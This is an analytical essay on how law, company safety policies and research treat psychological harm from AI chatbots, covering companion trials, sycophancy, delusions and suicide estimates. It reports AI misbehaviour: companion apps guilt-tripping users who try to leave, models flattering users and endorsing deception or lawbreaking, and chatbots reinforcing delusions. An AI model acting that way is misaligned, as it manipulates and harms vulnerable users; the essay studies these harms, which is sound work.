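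The fixed sum could help people with psychological injuries, because they would not have to prove how much money their distress was worth. But they can sue only over a breach of the statute. Suppose the isolated woman's companion told her every morning that it was an AI and had an excellent suicide protocol, but complained about her friends every evening. Its operator would have met all the law's requirements for adult users. New York's companion law, which California's closely follows, also concentrates on disclosure and on users who express suicidal thoughts.

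The table compares the rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties.

| Rule | Does psychological harm count? | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Practically never | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in specified kinds of incident | Fines for breaking reporting and planning duties: up to $1 million in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York and Illinois |
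| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Yes | Significant harm, through manipulation or deception | Ban, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents (draft guidance) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Serious psychological disease | Report within 15 days, then investigate |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes, in incident reports | Serious harm to mental health | Report within 15 days |
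| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | Medically recognised damage | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, equally with physical harm | Varies by duty; significant harm for much content that affects children | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| FTC statement on unfairness | Not ordinarily | Extreme cases with tangible injury | Orders to stop the practice |
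| California's SB 243 | Mainly suicide and self-harm | Breach of a listed duty that injures someone | Lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

Other laws fill much of the gap that the catastrophe laws leave, at least for suicide, for children and for diagnosed illness in Europe. They offer less protection to American adults whose lives get worse slowly and who never mention killing themselves, and the least against relational harm. None of the definitions in the table treats the loss of a friendship as a harm in itself.

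Fraser and colleagues would close this gap with a general duty of care, which would require companies to look after users without the law having to list every danger in advance. That suits harms that legislators can't easily predict. But companies would be unsure what the duty required, and cautious ones might respond with the blunt refusals that critics of liability already fear.

### What can block a model's release

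The largest AI companies also have safety policies, which set out the dangers that should hold back a model until it has better safeguards. In the 2025 versions, these dangers were mostly catastrophic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research.

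Google DeepMind came closer to covering psychological harm in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. It would not cover a companion chatbot that keeps one user at home in the evenings.

Companies deal with everyday psychological harm mainly through other tests. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Fraser and colleagues call OpenAI's approach to unhealthy relationships with chatbots world-leading, but say it offers little accountability or transparency. A test can delay a release only if the company decides beforehand which results are unacceptable, and outsiders can check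 this only if the company publishes that threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and user trials looked good. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. Psychological risks can therefore stop a release at OpenAI in principle, though the commitment is looser than the one for biological weapons.

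American law widens this difference. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans for catastrophic risk, and California can fine them if they don't. A company that quietly dropped its test for emotional reliance would not violate SB 53. It might face a consumer-law claim if it had misled customers about the test, but it could avoid that by announcing the change.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that work on AI safety has mostly dealt with hate speech, harmful content, dangerous information and malicious users, while the public also worries about mental health and about people losing skills they no longer practise. They call addiction and deskilling overlooked risks. This is largely right about the thresholds in the frontier laws and company frameworks, but it fits the EU's manipulation guidelines poorly, since those discuss dependence and addictive design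 at some length. It also doesn't follow that these risks need the same controls as biological weapons. Catastrophic risks warrant stricter checks before release because a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot after a week of problems, but can't reverse a pandemic. That difference doesn't justify having no published limits for addiction and deskilling.

### What would settle the matter

Definitions set out what regulators could do about psychological harm, but only enforcement will show how much weight they give it in practice. The clearest test would be whether a European regulator applied the manipulation ban to an AI companion whose users had become depressed or isolated, but not suicidal. A penalty would show that the word "psychological" in the guidelines has some effect on enforcement. A few years without such a case would prove less, because manipulation of this kind may be rare,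 or regulators may be short of staff. If a regulator received well-documented complaints and pursued only those that involved a death, that would be much better evidence that it gives psychological harm too little weight.

Upcoming official reports won't fill much of this gap. New York will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 2028, and Illinois from 2029, but their definitions exclude psychological harm. Operators of companion chatbots in California must report their crisis referrals each year from July 2027. Those figures will show how often users seemed to be in danger, but not how many the chatbot made worse. They also won't include people who merely stopped seeing their friends.

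A record of each release would help show how much weight a company gives psychological harm, if it listed the psychological tests, the result that would have blocked the launch and what the company did. Suppose a developer delayed three of its last twenty models over cybersecurity and none over emotional reliance. The lack of reliance delays would mean little if every model had passed the reliance test. But if five had failed and the company had released them on schedule, it would be hard to argue that the test carried much weight.

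## What studies of AI companions and AI advice have found

Researchers have run several trials and followed some users for about a year, and have mostly found average effects on well-being that are small or too close to zero to detect. Companies need to know how ordinary use affects people to set sensible limits on emotional reliance, and regulators need to know it to judge those limits.

Many of these results are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Answers to a 0 to 10 question about life satisfaction typically have an SD of about 2 points, so an effect of 0.05 SD would move someone's answer by a tenth of a point.

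### Trials of companionship

Measuring whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse off requires a comparison group that doesn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

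The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and again after two, but not at the end. The chatbot may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't supply. They did not become dependent on it. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. People who seek out a companion may respond differently from people who are paid to try one.

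The trial's main weakness is its small size. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is nearly a point on a life-satisfaction question. The result is decent evidence against a large average effect in either direction within three weeks, but it is little evidence for or against a small one.

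Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a much larger trial, but every participant used a chatbot. It appears to be the 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users in which Shi and colleagues measured a growing preference for AI as a confidant. The team varied whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. A March 2025 version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed. The later version reports no significant effects from any of these conditions, so the earlier differences are now weak evidence.

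The March version also contains a correlation that critics of chatbots often cite. People who chose to talk for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely they had been at the start. They also saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. The link with loneliness was weak, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. And because Fang and colleagues didn't decide who talked for longer, a bad month could have caused both the long conversations and the loneliness. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, possibly because of the time of year.

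*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trials on design, which were run in Britain. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with users. At one extreme it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, and at the other it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

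Over the four weeks, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less but want them more. On a 100-point scale, users rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Their interest in having an AI companion in future also rose by about 6 points.

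None of this detectably changed their psychosocial health. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 SD (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 SD, which could easily be chance. The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotions every day ended the month 0.06 SD lower in emotional health than people who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political discussions helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

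Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the AI while enjoying it less, a divergence between wanting and liking that the team regards as a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, the figure was 11. The team calls these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine. But the "harm" here is a pattern in weekly ratings, and the same trial found no fall in well-being from relationship-seeking AI, so the pattern is better seen as a risk factor that deserves attention. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the typical model that companies released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to that setting.

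### A year of ordinary use

A four-week study may be too short to detect the loss of friendships. The evidence on longer periods comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use chatbots.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When someone's social use of chatbots rose, their loneliness later tended to rise, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

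The link from loneliness to chatbot use and the link from chatbot use to more loneliness appeared on different measures, so these findings don't establish a vicious circle. If chatbot use does isolate people, the effect should eventually appear on the broader measure. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, came closest to studying the kind of slow withdrawal that the invented woman experienced. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Intensive use at the start predicted intensive use at the end, which was associated with lower well-being, but it did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The indirect links between early use and later well-being were −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations.

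In a second analysis, people whose use at follow-up was 1 SD more intense than average reported spending 0.17 SD less time with others in person. Each additional SD of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being, and multiplying the two figures gives a loss of roughly 0.02 SD. Apart from this, 1 SD more intense use went with 0.06 SD lower well-being, which was not statistically significant. Even if that whole difference were real, the two losses together would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

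Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that chatbots displace human company. Their data fit that explanation but don't test it well, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. Users who reported seeing few people may already have been seeing few people at the time of the first survey. Unhappiness could also have led them to stay home and talk to chatbots.

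Another problem is that 63% of participants didn't answer the second survey. Most of them had left the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. The people who did return had been less happy at the start and had used Character.AI less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this as well as they could, but they couldn't find out what happened to heavy users who dropped out. Average life satisfaction was also lower in the second survey than in the first (4.41 against 4.99 out of 7). This doesn't prove that it declined, since unhappier people were more likely to answer twice and the study included no non-users for comparison.

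Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes how people with few friends might turn to companions, then see even less of other people and grow lonelier. A one-time survey would find a correlation between companion use and loneliness even if lonely people turned to companions but grew no lonelier afterward. Repeated surveys are better because they show what changed first, but they can't account for everything that happens in between. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in March, and by June he is lonelier and talks to a chatbot every night. Surveys taken before and after will link his loneliness to the chatbot even if it has made his evenings easier.

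### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not build up from one day to the next.

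Temporary relief from loneliness is easy to undervalue because a survey at the start and end of a month will miss an hour of relief every evening. That hour is worth something even if the person is just as lonely the next morning. In the British trials, relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding AI did, although this advantage shrank over the month.

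The value of the relief a chatbot provides also depends on the alternative. In a 2026 experiment, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had first-year university students text daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Texting with a fellow student reduced loneliness more, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did appear to ease negative mood, and the researchers warn that their study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. De Freitas points out that the students had briefly met their human partners in person, which may have helped those conversations. Still, a student who could easily text a classmate misses out on that conversation by spending the evening with a chatbot, while someone with nobody to text does not.

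Developers can also design chatbots to encourage people to connect with each other. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing a journal, going for a walk or paying somebody a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. By the sixth week, app users' reported positive feelings were about 0.33 SD higher. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among app users, who also felt a stronger sense of belonging at their college. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly.

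The gain in positive feelings is larger than any of the average harms in the studies above, but there are reasons to discount it. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, while those given a new well-being app may have expected to feel better. The team measured a dozen outcomes, and several improvements, including the one in loneliness, were barely statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares. An independent trial comparing Flourish with another engaging app would be more convincing. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that chatbots are inherently bad for people. Flourish users spent perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app, which repeatedly encouraged them to connect with other people, unlike a companion that complains when its user leaves.

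De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The audit did not address whether they also made people's lives worse.

### Advice and flattery

Many people who would never want an AI companion still ask chatbots for advice about a job or a marriage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people follow such advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while one of the nine groups discussed hobbies.

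Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. More than 60% followed even advice that the researchers classed as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Following this advice did not leave them better off than the hobby group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being, a slight difference. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points and could have been due to chance. The advice may still have been useful, because the comparison group also had a pleasant chat with a chatbot and often took its suggestions, and the trial had no group that went without a chat. The trial also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and a second AI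 model screened out potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

In each group of the trial, roughly 6% to 8% of people crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up, or got clearly worse. The rate was about the same whether they had talked about a failing relationship or about gardening. This matters for judging individual stories, because someone who looked only at the people who had asked for advice could easily have blamed the chatbot for every case in which a person got worse.

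Measures of users' average well-being may also miss some of the harm from bad advice, since part of it falls on other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often, even when the user had deceived someone or broken the law. The Decoder describes a mild case, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

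In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. This is the best experimental evidence so far that an ordinary chatbot can damage relationships between people. Companies can make their chatbots less sycophantic, so a plaintiff could cite the experiments to argue that a less flattering design would have served her better.

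These experiments don't show that anyone lost a friendship. They measured what people were willing to do, and someone who feels in the right at first may apologise a few days later. People also get flattery from their friends, not only from chatbots. To establish relational harm, researchers would have to follow real quarrels for some months and count how many ended in reconciliation, preferably by asking the other person too. The user's life satisfaction or opinion of the chatbot would be a poor substitute, because a man who has convinced himself that his sister was entirely to blame for a quarrel may feel fine.

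### When a companion changes or disappears

The clearest evidence of distress concerns people who lose a companion or find that its behaviour has changed. De Freitas summarises a study of Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, which found that users' Reddit posts then became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users reacted more mildly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 models with GPT-5, except for those who thought of the chatbot as a partner.

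In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reaction across the industry, identifying 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of these events, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for trends unrelated to companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these reactions were stronger when a change removed the features people had used to maintain the relationship.

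These figures describe forums, not individuals. Upset users are more likely to post after a shutdown, so a forum can become more distressed without any one member getting worse. Do and colleagues included a change only if a companion had vanished altogether or users had reacted badly, so their results don't describe the average update. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether a decline lasts.

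Even with those limits, this distress has a more certain cause than most. The company chose the shutdown date, so there is no question of lonely people having been drawn to the shutdown. The harm can also occur even if companions are good for people and, if anything, is worst for those who valued theirs most.

This creates a difficulty for regulators, because half of the 30 events happened at least partly for safety or legal compliance. One was Character.AI's decision in 2025 to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, which followed Sewell Setzer's death and distressed some of the teenagers it was meant to protect. Removing a dangerous feature may well be worth that distress, but regulators should take it into account. Companies can also reduce it at little expense. An experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that people felt less loss if they were warned in advance that an AI interaction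 would end, particularly if they were strongly attached. A month's notice and a way to save old conversations would be a modest requirement.

### What averages can hide

The table sets the trials and surveys of well-being side by side.

| Study | Comparison | Length | Average difference in well-being or loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 21 days | None detected |
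| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | 28 days | None detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | 4 weeks | 0.00 SD in emotional health, 0.04 SD in social health (not significant) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or a chat about hobbies | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | None that lasted |
| Cachia and colleagues | Support app or waiting list | 6 weeks | Small gains, none in depression or anxiety |
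| Folk and Dunn | Survey, no assigned groups | 1 year | More use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | Survey, no assigned groups | About 1 year | Indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03 SD |

Nobody in these trials used a chatbot as heavily as the people in the worrying stories do. Participants in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Abbey, the woman who considers herself married to her companion, was spending 15 hours a day with it. The trials therefore do not reveal much about the harms of such heavy use.

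However, short trials with unfamiliar chatbots may be more realistic than they sound. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk once a week to a plain study chatbot. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. This supports using such trials to study how people become attached, but not the effects of years of attachment.

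An average near zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. In the British trial, the plausible range for relationship-seeking AI's average effect on emotional health went as low as −0.05 SD. The AI would produce that average if it lowered the emotional health of one user in twenty by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else. On the life-satisfaction scale, a fall that large would be about 2 points out of 10. The top of the range would equally allow one user in twenty to gain as much. The trial gives no reason to believe that either happened, but it can't rule them out.

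Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep people in crisis out of such studies, to filter dangerous replies and to step in when someone is struggling, but each precaution makes the trial safer than the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users have a history of severe depression, and that a chatbot seriously harms 10 of them and 9 of the other 900. The rate of harm is 1.9%. A trial that excluded everyone with such a history would find a rate of 1% and miss more than half of the people harmed.

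Including vulnerable people in a trial helps to detect harms to them only if there are enough of them. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 more vulnerable Replika users in their trial, who were lonelier and had more mental health problems, with the other 47. The vulnerable users did not report larger effects on their relationships. That is mildly reassuring, but a harm that affects one vulnerable person in fifty would probably not have appeared among 31 people. These trials could not have shown how far chatbots contribute to delusions and suicide.

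The trials also used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the version of Replika available at the time. Companies have since released more capable models, which may be better at detecting distress, more absorbing, or both.

### A trial that could settle the size of the effect

The most useful study would randomly vary the design of a popular chatbot for people who already use it. Half would keep the normal version, and the rest would get one that flatters less, doesn't protest when they leave and sometimes asks about their friends. This would avoid much of the ethical problem with studying vulnerable users, because nobody would get a riskier chatbot than the one they already use, and the researchers could add the same emergency support for both groups.

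The study should last at least a year and ask about life satisfaction, loneliness, symptoms of depression and the number of people each user had seen in the past week. If users agreed, a friend or relative could also answer the last question. The study would need about 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, or a rise in the share of people who get clearly worse from 7% to 8%. If at least 1,100 people in each group had a history of serious mental illness, the study could also detect a rise from 20% to 25% among them.

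To compare chatbot use with no chatbot, rather than with a better design, researchers could recruit heavy users who want to cut down, and help half of them do so immediately and the other half six months later. The users would have to cut down gradually, and the researchers would have to keep measuring for months, because people who give up a companion overnight may grieve for it. In a short study, researchers would mistake that grief for proof that the companion had been good for them.

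A few thousand volunteers would be enough for the study of cutting down on use, but only a company could easily run the larger trial. The industry has used this method before. Chai, a companion app, has experimented on its users by hiding every conversation more than 14 days old. Following up a year later to ask users how their lives were going would be new.

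## How far chatbots cause delusions, self-harm and suicide

Trials are too small to detect outcomes as rare as delusions, self-harm and suicide, so researchers rely on medical records, chat logs, company estimates and individual cases. This evidence makes it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

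A delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and can also occur in severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. "AI psychosis" is a popular label for cases that involve chatbots, not a diagnosis.

### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is named after a psychiatric condition in which two people reinforce the same delusion, and suggests that a chatbot and its user can do something similar. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team left him out of lunch and that it felt deliberate. The chatbot says his suspicion makes sense, because companies train chatbots partly on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. He grows surer and describes the next small slight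 as part of a campaign against him. His earlier messages are still in the conversation, so the chatbot's next reply also assumes the campaign is real.

The loop works only if he mistakes agreement for evidence. If he begins 20% sure that the campaign exists (odds of 1 to 4) and each supportive reply multiplies those odds by 1.5, he is about 65% sure after five replies and about 94% sure after ten. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the campaign existed, its replies are not evidence and he should still be 20% sure. A sceptical friend who cut the odds by a third after each reply would keep him at 20%, which is one reason isolation could make the loop more dangerous.

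Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by running 300 short conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. However, the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that language models can produce the loop between themselves, but not that people respond in the same way.

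In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to go on for more than twice as long.

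These logs fit the proposed loop, but the researchers kept only those with signs of delusion and had no comparison group. If the same chatbots flatter healthy users just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people were harmed.

Evidence from more ordinary conversations is mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1 over four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over time, which could let a mistaken belief go unexamined. But when the distress came from within, such as from self-doubt, the chatbot also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users to outside help, so it was not simply echoing them.

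### Judging whole conversations

Most safety tests score a single reply or the last message in a short exchange. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that these tests miss how people come to harm. For example, two conversations might both end with the chatbot recommending a doctor, but in one it gently questions the user's belief from the start, while in the other it first agrees with the belief ten times. A test of the last message would give both the same score.

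Morrin would instead record, at every turn, whether the chatbot confirms a delusion, enables harm or offers help. The tests would also have to be longer, because harmful spirals often last hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI has published one 40-turn test, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies about self-harm as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

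Even a full transcript doesn't reveal a person's state of mind, so Morrin also wants researchers to ask people how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how they slept that night.

Alarming results from simulated conversations are easy to misread. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases and ran them on four models. Another AI model judged that 37% of the replies it classified made harm more likely. But the researchers wrote the simulated users' decline into the scenarios, so the users got worse whatever the chatbot said. The judging model also saw each reply without the conversation before it. The 37% therefore measures how often models reply badly in hard cases, not how often people get worse.

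### OpenAI's estimates

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users that September, so these shares amount to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

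Detecting rare conditions is difficult, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 200 of a million users had psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 180 of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others would flag about 680 people. That is 0.07% of users, when the true share would be 0.02%, and nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would have neither condition. A detector can also miss people, such as those who refer to suicide indirectly.

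Even a perfect detector would count distress that users already had along with any that ChatGPT caused. The figures also cover a single week, so the number over a year would be much higher if different people show these signs each week.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users above 900 million. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, that would now be about 1.35 million people a week. The share may have changed, and OpenAI warned that later estimates might not be comparable because its methods would change. OpenAI also estimated that its October update had cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That estimate is based on OpenAI's own standards for ChatGPT's replies, and doesn't establish that fewer users came to harm.

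### What psychiatric records show

Psychiatric records are better evidence of illness than a company's automated detector because clinicians have examined the patients. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

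In a larger American study of psychosis, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They judged that 28 of them, or 0.013%, had psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The Danish rate for delusions was similar, at 11 in about 54,000, or 0.02%.

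Neither percentage measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominators include patients who never used one and patients whose doctors never asked about it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but the records can't show how many cases went unrecorded. They also leave out anyone who became ill without seeing a psychiatrist.

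The Vanderbilt team classified what the chatbot seemed to have done in each of the 28 cases. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and set off new ones in only three, according to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. In another six, the chatbot was itself the subject of the delusion. Raters made these judgements from clinical notes, using a scale that nobody has clinically validated.

The researchers also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, so AI can evidently feature in a delusion without having contributed to it.

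Of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. One of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, suggests that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and chatbots always have an answer. The difference could also arise because doctors ask new patients more about recent changes in their lives, and so hear about chatbots more often.

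Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model, in May 2024. The timing is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because slightly more than half of the study period came after the release. About 16 cases would have fallen there if they had been spread evenly, and growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness could explain much of the remaining difference.

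### How many deaths could go unnoticed

ChatGPT has 900 million users. If 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without any effect from chatbots, that is 90,000 deaths a year, or about 1,700 a week. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt. There could therefore be thousands of harrowing transcripts even if ChatGPT had never changed the outcome. The 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found in the news are too few and too selectively reported to be evidence against this possibility.

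A number that large can also make a great deal of real harm hard to detect. Suppose researchers followed a group of chatbot users and an equally large group of non-users, otherwise just like them, for a year. The table gives the smallest rise in the suicide rate that they would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last column applies that rise to all 900 million users.

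| People in each group | Suicides expected in each group | Smallest rise likely to be detected | Extra deaths a year among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 44% | About 40,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 13% | About 12,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 4% | About 3,600 |

If 100 deaths are expected, chance alone could easily produce 85 or 115. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 20%, they would cause 18,000 deaths a year, but a study with a million people in each group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the increase.

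Real studies would do worse, because users and non-users differ in other ways. Suppose lonely people are both more likely to use chatbots and more likely to die by suicide. If this alone made the users' suicide rate 5% higher, chatbots would appear to cause 4,500 deaths a year. A larger study would not remove this error. If users were healthier than non-users to begin with, the difference could hide 4,500 deaths a year that chatbots did cause.

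Studying the people most at risk would help more than enlarging the whole study. If one user in 1,000 is prone to delusions and has ten times the usual risk of suicide, a sycophantic chatbot that doubled that risk would cause 900 extra deaths a year. That would raise suicides among all users by only 1%, too little for any study in the table to detect reliably. But if researchers compared 100,000 of these vulnerable people who used the chatbot with 100,000 similar people who didn't, they would expect about 200 deaths against 100 and would almost certainly detect the difference.

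### Started, worsened or failed to help

People who blame a chatbot for a crisis may mean that it started the crisis, made an existing one worse, or failed to help, and each claim needs different evidence.

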